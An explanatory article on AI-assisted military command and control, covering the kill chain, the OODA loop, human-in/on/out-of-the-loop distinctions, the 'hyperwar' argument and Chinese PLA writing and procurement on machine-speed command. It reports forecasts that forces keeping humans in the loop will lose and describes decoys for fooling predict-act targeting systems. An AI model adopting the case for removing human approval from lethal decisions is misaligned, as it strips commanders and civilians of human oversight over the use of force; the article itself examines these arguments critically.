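# AI-assisted command and control, decision speed and the human in the loop

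## What are command and control, the OODA loop and a human in the loop?

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems a commander uses to direct military forces. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines it as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over the forces given to a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes it more simply as how the US Defense Department makes operational decisions.

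Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in command and control (C2). Software sorts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans much faster than a human staff can. Some military theorists, notably Chinese writers, expect forces commanded at machine speed to defeat forces that wait for human decisions. Others see AI as a way to support human decisions. Much of the dispute depends on a few terms that soldiers, lawyers and journalists use differently.

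A commander works through a staff of intelligence analysts, operations planners, lawyers and liaison officers from other services. The US Air Force describes command and control as planning, preparing, executing and assessing, done repeatedly and often at the same time. Roughly, the staff reduces more information than one person could read to a few options, then turns the commander's choice into orders that crews can carry out.

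### One air strike, from sighting to damage assessment

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had left a large crater at the target. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses this strike to introduce the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It dates from the late 1990s, when General John Jumper of the Air Force wanted to hit newly discovered targets in under ten minutes, a goal many colleagues thought unrealistic.

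Most planned air strikes begin as entries in a schedule that staff draw up days ahead. Baghdad was a case of what American forces call dynamic targeting, in which the target turns up too late for the schedule. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what staff do at each step. In the find step, they detect a possible target, here through the reported sighting, and weigh it against the commander's priorities. In the fix step, they point sensors at it until they know what it is and where, diverting an aircraft from another job if necessary. For one man in a city, that means narrowing his location from a neighbourhood to a building. They also estimate how long the opportunity will last. In the track step, they follow the target, and if they lose it they go back to fixing, or even to finding.

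Most of the deliberation happens in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and an aircraft to deliver it, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. They check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and the list of places that nobody may strike. Then someone with the authority approves or rejects the attack. This can be the longest of the six steps, though staff can shorten it by starting parts of it while colleagues are still fixing and tracking.

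In the engage step, the headquarters confirms that the target is hostile and sends an order, which the crew must receive and understand. In the assess step, staff use sensors again to see what the strike did and decide whether to repeat it. In Baghdad, staff could see the crater but not whether Saddam Hussein had been in the building. American troops captured him alive that December.

The bomber changed course 48 minutes into the sixty, so flying to the target and dropping the bombs took twelve minutes at most. AI might shorten the long stretch in the middle, when people were checking, choosing and asking permission.

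### The OODA loop

The kill chain lists the steps for attacking one target. The OODA loop is a more general model of the decision cycle, the repeated sequence from noticing something to acting on it and seeing the result. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed it from the 1970s onwards and used it as the basis for a wider theory of why the quicker side wins.

OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act. The US Marine Corps explains these steps in *Command and Control Theory*. To observe is to take in information about oneself, the surroundings and the enemy. To orient is to work out what that information means, using estimates, assumptions and judgments to form a mental picture. A decision may be an instant reaction or a deliberate plan. Acting includes passing on the decision, supervising it and watching what follows, which brings the commander back to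 observing.

In the Baghdad strike, observing covers the sighting and any sensor data. Orienting means working out whether the man seen is really the target, how good the source is, who else is in the building and whether he will stay. The approval is the decision, and the order and the bombing are the action. The other side runs a loop too. A man who suspects that someone has seen him also observes, orients, decides and acts, in this case by leaving.

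### Where AI enters

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations that a person can accept or reject. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compares consumer software that finds the cheapest flight to military software that finds an aircraft for an air strike.

If the 2 p.m. report had reached a headquarters with the software now available, the first change would have been in how staff sorted sensor data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social-media posts. According to Palantir, it can alert users when the data meet conditions they have set. An analyst could ask for all the data on one neighbourhood instead of going through each feed in turn.

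Image-recognition models would then label objects in the pictures, such as vehicles, weapons and aircraft. Identifying a person by face is a different task, and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm, has offered Ukraine a system for it that the company says draws on 10 billion images. Wood and colleagues consider the system's overall reliability unclear, and a strike on one man would depend on that reliability more than on anything else on the screen.

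If there were several targets for the same bomber, software could rank them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of an officer who directs artillery and missiles for an army corps. The software reports likely threats, ranks them by priority and suggests which friendly units could best engage them.

It could also draft courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission, for a commander to choose from. For Baghdad, the options might have been to strike at once with the nearest bomber, to wait for an aircraft with smaller bombs, or to keep watching and follow him when he left. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several such options, and warns staffs against relying too much on factors an algorithm can quantify.

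Matching weapons to targets is the most mechanical of these jobs. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) reports that Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually fielding a command system that does this and proposes strike options. Once a person has decided, decision-support software can also write the order in the required format and send it.

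The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported platform for intelligence, targeting and command. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of operational headquarters, had licences for it.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them with no further human action. Decision support software does not carry out attacks. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons in the phase in which forces carry out an attack, and decision support in several phases, including the much earlier one in which staff build target lists. An autonomous weapon need not contain any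 AI, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can attack it at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms the people on the bus only if somebody acts on it. The ICRC bases its distinction on that human decision, so software can supply a weapon with information without being an autonomous weapon, provided a person decides whether to act. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who relies too heavily on the system can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations, which makes the two kinds of system harder to tell apart in practice.

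Public debate often conflates different types of military AI. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons, "lethal autonomous" weapons and "agentic warfare", a contractor's phrase for AI that plans and carries out multi-step actions. This leads to bad arguments because, as Wood and colleagues point out, a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. For example, the objection that a machine kills without a human decision does not apply to software that gives an analyst a ranked list. The concern with that software is that analysts trust its lists too much, which is not an issue for a drone that has no analyst. The rules also differ. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy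 in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" is one of three standard phrases for a person's role when a system is about to act. It means that the system cannot act until a person approves. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator decides whether to engage.

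With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Patriot air-defence system works this way when its operators switch it to automatic mode, and it then engages incoming missiles and aircraft without waiting for a command. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radars after launch and destroys them.

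These positions depend as much on how a force runs a system as on the hardware. Anduril has marketed the same Altius as having an operator on the loop, and a Patriot crew moves between positions by changing the system's mode.

Decision-support software, by definition, keeps a person in the loop, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The phrase tells us who approves a decision, not how much that person knows or how long they have. Two officers could both be in the loop for the Baghdad strike with very different knowledge of the case. One might have followed it for forty minutes, questioned the people who handle the source and seen the building from two angles. The other might have only a name, a pin on a map, a confidence score and thirty seconds before the next case comes up.

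The US Marine Corps wrote in the 1990s that people who see an event for themselves have a feel for how uncertain it is, but usually lose that feel when the information comes second-hand. An impressive display also makes the information look more reliable than it is. Speed makes this worse. Raska argues that in fast engagements operators may have to act on a machine's output before they can check its sources or logic.

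An approval can also become outdated before the weapon strikes. Pentagon policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon, roughly the in-the-loop category, attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is hard to say whether approval to attack the formation covers a lone tank under some trees. "Meaningful human control", a standard common in international debate, is an attempt to address this problem by requiring that a person understand what a system does and be able to change it. Governments have not agreed on what would satisfy it.

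### Three questions about speed

Whether AI-assisted command can outpace human-centred decision-making is really three questions, and people often offer evidence on one as an answer to another.

One question is whether the machine is faster at a given task. It often is, but the most quoted figure measures staffing rather than speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. This does not show how many minutes passed between a sighting and a strike.

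Another question is whether the whole cycle gets faster. Suppose that choosing the weapon took five of the 48 minutes in Baghdad, with everything else waiting on it, and that software had cut this to zero. The bombs would have landed at 2:55 instead of 3:00. Staff software can't shorten some delays, such as a missile's flight time. By Benitez's figure, a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound needs 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. Other delays arise in related processes. The American cycle for planning each day's air sorties still takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle to shortening it with AI is access to data, much of which individual units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets. They add that artillery that fires sooner and more often will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too.

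The last question is whether the faster side does better. The US Marine Corps values speed relative to the enemy, and says action has to be meaningful as well as rapid. The US Air Force warns its targeting staffs that compressing the decision cycle raises risk because it leaves less time for coordination, and it lists friendly fire and harm to civilians among the dangers to weigh. People thought the Baghdad strike was fast enough for 2003 to deserve a medal, but it missed the man it targeted. A quicker staff might have caught him if he had just left, but would have bombed the wrong building sooner if he was never there.

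## Why would the side that decides faster win?

John Boyd based his case for speed on fighter combat. He concluded from the Korean War fights between American F-86s and MiG-15s that a pilot gains an edge from an aircraft that can change speed and direction faster than the opponent's, because the pursuer keeps reacting to a turn that has already ended. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefings Boyd revised into the 1990s, extended this idea from pilots to armies. His other early examples were the German defeat of France in 1940 and the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976.

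### From an old picture to a collapse

A force acts on information about the enemy that is about one decision cycle old. Suppose Blue completes a cycle every 30 minutes and Red every 60. At noon Red sees Blue's tanks north of a river and starts planning an attack on them. Blue moves at 12:30 and again at 1:00. At 1:00 Red attacks the position that Blue left half an hour earlier. Red's staff then look and plan again, and attack at 2:00 using information that is two moves out of date.

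This gives Red a constant handicap, since it is an hour behind at one o'clock and still an hour behind at five. Boyd used psychology to explain how a handicap becomes a defeat. He thought that commanders who face unexpected and threatening moves can't form a picture that fits those moves, so they overreact to some things and underreact to others. Boyd's list of the effects, which Price (2023) examines in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, runs from uncertainty and doubt through mistrust and confusion to panic and chaos. A staff that mistrusts its reports might ask for each one to be confirmed. That makes its cycle longer and its next picture more out of date, so one error helps to cause another.

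Boyd wanted commanders to lengthen the enemy's cycle as well as shorten their own, so jamming a radio network or faking an attack can serve the same purpose as a quicker staff. Richards, an associate of Boyd's, describes the method in *The Essence of Strategy* (2017) as repeatedly changing the situation faster than the other side can work it out. He illustrates it with the Mongol invasion of the Khwarazmian empire in Central Asia in 1219–20. He first maps the routes of the Mongol columns, then shows the same map as the Khwarazmian ruler would have known it, with rumours and reports of terror in place of the columns. But Boyd also credited the Mongols with better mobility, communications, intelligence and leadership, so the example doesn't show how much quick decisions achieved by themselves.

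### Hyperwar

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, applied this reasoning to machines in their article "On Hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's scenes of autonomous swarms that fight on land, at sea, in the air and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. The American Security Project quotes a definition of hyperwar as conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, so that each cycle becomes nearly instant. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Husain and Allen expect this to come from several technologies together, including computer vision, fast networks and small, powerful computers close to the fighting.

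The argument is that human approval takes up a larger share of the decision cycle as machines speed up the rest. Say an officer needs two minutes to read a recommendation and approve it. In a 60-minute cycle, that is about 3 percent of the time, too little to be worth removing. If machines do everything else in ten seconds, the same two minutes make up 92 percent of the cycle. An opponent whose machines need no approval could then complete 13 cycles in the time the officer's side completes one. Chinese military writers have made similar arguments.

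Husain's company sold AI, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. His later work with Allen put more weight on reliability. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) still expected automation to minimise human control over most decisions, but they urged the United States to adopt safer AI whose workings people can explain.

Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that after 2030 AI will run military operations entirely, at least in the decisive opening engagements, and that any country that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. This forecast depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lacey defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He expects AGI by 2035 even on a pessimistic reading of the AI companies' forecasts.

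The argument depends on the quality of the machine's judgment as much as on its speed. Waiting for the commander wastes time if the machine judges as well, but may be worthwhile if it judges worse. Lacey's evidence from current systems is about speed. He reports that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude made it ten times faster again. These figures suggest that software can help a human staff a great deal, but they don't show that a force would do better without the staff.

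Lacey still wants officers to study war in great depth. If machines run the battle, people have to put their understanding into the instructions they write beforehand, and they won't have time to correct any that are badly written.

### A launcher that stays for 45 minutes

An invented example helps show when speed matters. A drone spots a missile launcher just as it stops in a wood to reload. Reloading takes 45 minutes, during which the launcher cannot fire, and then it drives away.

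If a launcher leaves a wood 45 minutes after it is sighted, a force that needs 60 minutes from sighting to impact hits the wood 15 minutes after the launcher has left. A force that needs 30 minutes destroys it with 15 minutes to spare. Cutting the time further, from 30 minutes to 10, gains nothing against this launcher, because a 30-minute strike already destroys it before it can fire.

Speed helps when it makes the cycle shorter than the time the information stays valid. That time varies widely between targets, as these invented figures illustrate.

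| Target | Information stays valid for | 60-minute cycle | 30-minute cycle | 10-minute cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | 2 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Convoy at a halt | 20 minutes | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Launcher reloading | 45 minutes | Too late | In time | In time |
| Bridge | Months | In time | In time | In time |

The hyperwar argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles. A person who takes three minutes to approve an interception would probably be too late, which is why navies and air-defence units already let some systems fire automatically. The argument is weakest for a target such as a bridge, where a staff could take a week to decide whether to strike.

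Suppose instead that the drone is equally likely to spot the launcher at any point in the 45 minutes. The 30-minute force then succeeds only if the sighting comes in the first 15 minutes, which happens one time in three. The 10-minute force succeeds if it comes in the first 35 minutes, which happens 78 percent of the time. A force that hunts many launchers and finds them at random times would gain a lot from the second cut. The enemy can also get faster, and if its crews learn to reload in 25 minutes, the 30-minute force is too slow again.

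When a target stays in place for a while, faster machines can also give people more time to check it before they strike. If a launcher is seen on arrival and stays for 45 minutes, a commander with a 10-minute cycle could spend half an hour checking that it really is a launcher and still strike it five minutes before it leaves. The hyperwar argument rests on the assumption that a force will instead use every minute it saves to act sooner.

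The simple argument about time limits does not require anyone to be confused, since the launcher crew may be calm and still lose the race. Evidence that AI helps forces hit moving targets would support that argument, but it would not settle Boyd's larger claim that an opponent who keeps losing such races eventually becomes unable to function.

### Boyd's emphasis on orientation

Boyd's own views fit awkwardly with the case for machine speed. He called orientation the most important part of the loop, because a commander's experience, culture and training shape what he notices, what he decides and how he acts. He also warned that rapid action without harmony and initiative ends in chaos. After a run of American failures, including the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, he complained that the armed forces treated hardware as the solution, calling for more sensors, more computers and better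 displays.

One of his examples comes from the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. The Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish spent time listening to his subordinates' radio networks. He once heard a subordinate's headquarters forming an entirely false impression of the battle, and corrected it. A faster staff at that headquarters would have acted on the false impression sooner.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) builds on this part of Boyd's thinking. Johnson thinks automation helps when information is good and the judgments needed are fairly predictable, but in war neither is often the case. Machine-learning systems do worse where data are scarce or an enemy has tampered with them, and there is no set of past nuclear wars to train them on. Johnson does not think armed forces can solve this by keeping AI at the lower levels of command, because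 a junior officer's strike can have strategic consequences. Automating junior decisions therefore makes it more important that somebody at that level can tell when the machine is wrong.

One reply is that AI can speed up orientation too. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes tools that point out correlations, assess risks and suggest what is likely to happen next. It also cautions that models trained on past data can narrow a commander's view of the situation. Raska warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems, some less reliable than others, have each reinterpreted an event before anyone at headquarters hears of it.

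Part of Johnson's case is also out of date. He was writing mainly about narrow systems trained on fixed datasets, and AI models have since become much more general, so it is harder to argue in 2026 that machines cannot interpret an unfamiliar situation. The shortage of data about rare events and enemies' efforts to make data misleading are more lasting problems, although both affect human commanders too.

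### Cheap predictions and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to reach a similar conclusion. They divide a decision into four parts, which a Georgia Tech article about their work lists as data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a launcher. Judgment means working out the best action given one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction easy. When one part becomes easier to get, people use more of it, and the parts that go with it become more valuable.

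In the launcher case, software might estimate an 80 percent chance that the object is a launcher. Whether that is high enough to bomb it with a school 200 metres away depends on how much the commander values destroying a launcher and how much risk to the children he will accept. A better camera would not settle this. If the software finds 300 such objects a day, where analysts used to find ten, someone must make 30 times as many of these judgments or decide how to handle them in bulk.

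Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty and friction inside military organisations instead of quick robotic wars. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict that armed forces will become more complex as they try to supply the data and judgment that AI needs, and that enemies will attack both. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they described human judgment as a strategic liability as well as a strength.

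A supporter of hyperwar can answer that commanders can make their judgments in advance. They could order the system to strike anything that is at least 95 percent likely to be a launcher, provided no building stands within 500 metres. The machine would then apply the rule in a fraction of a second. But its decisions would be only as good as the rule, which would fail if a launcher were parked beside a refugee camp and the commander who wrote the rule hadn't thought of tents as buildings.

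Lacey's forecast challenges the argument more directly, since an AGI would by definition judge as well as a person. Human judgment would then no longer be scarce in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Somebody would still have to decide whose values the machine should apply, and that is a question of authority that cannot be settled by making the machine more capable.

### Fooling a system that acts on predictions

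Sam White of the US Army War College thinks the loop is already turning into something else, and describes three stages (White, 2026). Software first merges observing and orienting into recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. It then anticipates, mapping out what an enemy might do next. Finally, it predicts a single outcome, gives it a confidence score and acts if the score passes a set threshold. In this last stage, a person sets the conditions for action in advance, and nobody decides on each action as it happens.

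White's examples of this "predict-act" stage are mostly defensive. Aegis, which protects warships, and Israel's Iron Dome both calculate where an incoming threat will be and can fire interceptors automatically. White also includes Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on their own when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

Boyd wanted to act again before the enemy had finished responding, whereas a predict-act system moves before the enemy has done anything. Its advantage therefore depends on guessing correctly, and an enemy can exploit that by planting evidence for a wrong guess. Suppose the enemy works out that any object scoring above 90 percent draws a missile. He can add heat sources and wheel tracks to an inflatable launcher until it draws fire. Each decoy uses up a missile and may reveal where that missile was launched. Because the system reacts the same way every time, the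 trick keeps working until somebody notices. White adds that models built on historical data will miss a move that nobody has made before.

Human staffs fall for decoys too, and Boyd recommended deception because it works on people. A person who wonders why a launcher is parked in an open field might stop the strike, but a tired officer with twenty seconds to decide might not think to ask. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much more often software is fooled than staffs are, and White gives no figures for that.

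His remedies would keep the speed, but commanders would demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept a lower confidence score when defending against a fast attack. Special teams would try to fool their own side's systems, and staffs would have to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind randomly chosen machine-made plans. One reader commented under the essay that these measures come too late in the process. The reader argued that a combined sensor picture improves observation but isn't orientation, so a force that acts directly on it skips the step Boyd cared about most.

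### Delays that software cannot remove

In the launcher example, a cruise missile fired from 200 miles away cannot meet a 10-minute cycle, because its flight alone takes 20 minutes. An armed drone already circling over the wood could strike in a minute or two. For such targets, moving the weapon closer may save more time than improving the software.

Resupply and the time it takes for results to appear also limit the benefit of deciding faster. If a headquarters issues new orders every ten minutes but needs an hour to learn what a strike achieved, it will have made six decisions before it can complete the loop and learn whether the first one worked.

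Political decisions are slower still. Boyd noted that cycles get longer at higher levels of command, because there are more events to consider, and that the quick rhythm of small units has to fit inside the slower rhythm of the whole. A brigade might be able to strike a hundred launchers an hour, but if the launchers are across a border, it has to wait for a government to decide whether to widen the war, perhaps after talking to allies. Johnson lists other decisions of this kind, such as when to seek peace and when to step back in a crisis.

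A government can shorten the wait by giving permission in advance. Armies did this long before AI. Under what Western forces call mission command, a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the practice to nineteenth-century Prussia, where armies had become too fast and too spread out for one headquarters to direct a battle. Boyd thought this was how German forces kept getting ahead of their opponents in the Second World War. They saved time by trusting junior officers to decide, whereas in the hyperwar argument the speed comes from taking officers out of the decision.

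### What would test the argument

Some of the argument is true by definition, since human approval takes time and hyperwar means a conflict in which such approval is rare. Whether a force that drops human approval will win depends on several claims that researchers could test.

Testing the claim that AI shortens the whole cycle requires timed records, from first sighting to impact, for similar units with and without the software. The same records would show whether human approval is the slowest step. If a strike spends two minutes waiting for an officer and 25 minutes waiting for an aircraft, removing the officer won't help much. Cycles are hard to measure because staffs start one step before finishing another. Adding a division's 12 hours of planning to its 24 hours of carrying out an operation gives a 36-hour cycle, but divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster than that because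 they kept observing and adjusting as they moved.

To learn whether the saved minutes matter, a force would compare the length of its decision cycle with how long real targets stay in place. Many strikes arriving a few minutes late would be good evidence that faster decisions would help. If most failures come from misidentified targets, better checking would help more.

Boyd's claim that errors build up is the hardest to test, and Johnson notes that critics fault the OODA loop for weak evidence and for being difficult to disprove. Boyd's own list of fast armoured campaigns has 12 successes and five failures, which include North Africa in 1942 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. The list gives no cycle times for either side. Inferring from each victory that the winner must have been inside the loser's loop would make the theory impossible to disprove.

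A fairer test would fix the cycle times before anyone knows who has won. In a wargame, organisers could give both sides equal forces, let one decide twice as fast, and record every turn how far the slower side's map differs from the real positions. Boyd's theory predicts that the gap will grow, whereas a simple delay would leave it roughly constant. The organisers could then run the game again with decoys and a human check that adds two minutes to each of the faster side's turns, to see whether the check prevents enough mistakes to justify the extra time.

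## What does Chinese military writing expect of machine-speed command?

Chinese strategists divide the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies modern machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. Intelligentised warfare is the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is used throughout command, sensing and weapons. At the Communist Party's 2017 congress, Xi Jinping urged the PLA to move faster towards intelligentised warfare.

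In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Kania (2017) drew on Chinese journals, official plans and media reports. She found that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders would then shift from in the loop to on the loop. They would keep ultimate authority, and people would still plan, administer and supervise, but machines would make the individual combat decisions and do most of the fighting.

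This is close to the hyperwar argument that Allen and Husain published in the same year. But Kania saw no sign of a formal PLA strategy for AI and thought a consensus on removing people from the loop unlikely. The prediction's value as evidence of China's plans therefore depends on the kind of text it appears in.

### Official texts

Official documents deserve the most weight because they set the goals officers must work towards, but they contain little about AI in command. The government's 2017 national AI plan calls for AI to give strong support to command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, which is a much smaller role than the singularity writers had in mind.

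PLA doctrine explains why the Chinese military cares about speed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes two of its main ideas. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and headquarters that hold its forces together. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI, among other tools, to find the weak points in that system and strike them. Both resemble Boyd's advice to lengthen the enemy's decision cycle, and a force could follow both while its own commanders approved every strike.

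According to Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare and deliberately kept its definitions vague. In its latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (December 2025), the U.S. Department of Defense judged that China was still developing the necessary concepts and capabilities, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The department also reported that China had kept investing in AI for decision-making throughout 2024.

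China told United Nations weapons talks in 2021 that weapon systems should remain under human control, and in 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording leaves the PLA a lot of room in conventional war, because a commander on the loop still has some control. If the PLA adopted the singularity writers' model, it could still say that its weapons were under human control.

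### Officers, academics and the "command brain"

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese thinking comes from articles by individual officers, engineers and academics. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), for example, rests on 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. Such articles show that an idea is in circulation, but not that the PLA has adopted it. American writers have published similar forecasts, including Lacey's prediction that countries which keep people in the loop will lose, and few readers would treat those as Pentagon policy.

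AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, had a large influence on the early articles. Kania found that the match led to high-level PLA seminars, and one Chinese commentator compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But Go has complete rules, both players see every stone, and a program can play itself millions of times to find out which moves work. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy may be using weapons that nobody has faced before.

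Some Chinese writers call the system they want a "command brain". The phrase suggests a central AI that takes in reports from every sensor, works out what the enemy is doing and proposes orders. The American research agency DARPA tried something similar in the mid-2000s with Deep Green, a project that several PLA authors studied closely. Deep Green was meant to generate courses of action, compare them and predict their effects, so that a commander could stay ahead of the enemy's decision cycle.

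Senior Chinese officers who wrote about AI in command tended to expect a person to stay involved. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then directed the science and technology commission of the PLA's highest command body, predicted a profound military revolution, but he also expected human-machine hybrid intelligence to be the highest form of intelligence. Another general, Li Qiaoming, hoped that big data would make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Both men wanted machines to improve a commander's decisions, and American officers have usually described the purpose of their own software the same way.

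### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are better evidence of intentions than articles, because a unit that publishes a tender is prepared to pay. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the requests, then read a large subset by hand and checked the translations against the Chinese. Other researchers will struggle to repeat the work, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

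Several requests look like parts of a command brain. One unit wanted software to predict how certain types of events would unfold. Another wanted a "collaborative tactical cloud" to link reconnaissance with supporting fire with little delay. A third asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances greater than 200 miles. At least one request was for help planning operations in response to major events. The 80-aircraft and 200-mile figures are the buyer's requirements, and nobody outside the PLA knows whether a supplier met them.

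Most of the targeting tenders were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. These tasks rely mainly on sensors and image recognition, and better tracking software would not by itself remove the officer who authorizes a strike. The tenders therefore support the view that the PLA wants a faster kill chain, but they are much weaker evidence that it wants to remove people from it.

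Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail. The collection contains no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapons systems in it. They also could not tell which projects produced anything that units now use. The tenders could therefore lead readers to underestimate Chinese command software if the main systems are secret, or to overestimate it if most of the experiments failed.

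### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In an October 2025 article carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek, a language model developed in China, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said the task would have taken a team of military planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

Earlier reports described a different task. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), which drew on the university's website that May, described software that automatically generates scenarios for military simulations. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) also used the word "generated". According to dev.ua, Professor Fu Yanfang's team had moved away from scenarios that were written in advance and followed strict rules. Its software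 built scenarios from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the battlefield.

Generating a scenario means setting up an exercise by specifying the forces' positions, the terrain and the events they face. Assessing a scenario means working out what would happen and what a commander should do. The Reuters article presented the figure as evidence that AI had shortened the time between finding a target and carrying out an operation. Within five months, DroneXL (2025) had put the figure, which originally described preparing simulations, under a heading about cutting battlefield planning from 48 hours to 48 seconds.

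The arithmetic is also odd. Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds is about 208 a second. If the human team needed 48 hours for the same 10,000, it spent about 17 seconds on each, which is far too little to position two armies on a map, and the software was 3,600 times faster. The wording in GMT8 Press also allows that a person needs 48 hours for one scenario, which would make the software 36 million times faster. These readings differ by a factor of 10,000, so the comparison isn't much use as a measurement.

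The software may still be useful for training staff. A language model could plausibly set out the main elements of a scenario, and ordinary code could vary the weather, terrain and numbers thousands of times. But a commander with 10,000 scenarios has to decide which ones matter, and reading them at one minute each would take almost seven days. To show that the system speeds up command, the researchers would need to give the same problem to staffs with and without it, time them, and have officers judge the plans without knowing which staffs had used it.

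The evidence for other prototypes is similar. Beihang University, which specialises in aerospace, filed a patent on using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms facing small, low-flying targets. The company Landship says its technology can quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft, but CTech notes that this claim comes from a white paper promoting Landship's services. The patent shows that an idea has been worked out in some detail, but neither document shows that the PLA has deployed the technology. The extent of the PLA's deployment of such systems is a state secret, according to the Reuters investigation as summarised on OODA Loop.

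Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, had likewise found it difficult to evaluate the sophistication of weapon systems that Chinese firms advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentised".

### Chinese doubts

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, looking for reservations, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers at PLA institutions wrote 20 of those 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

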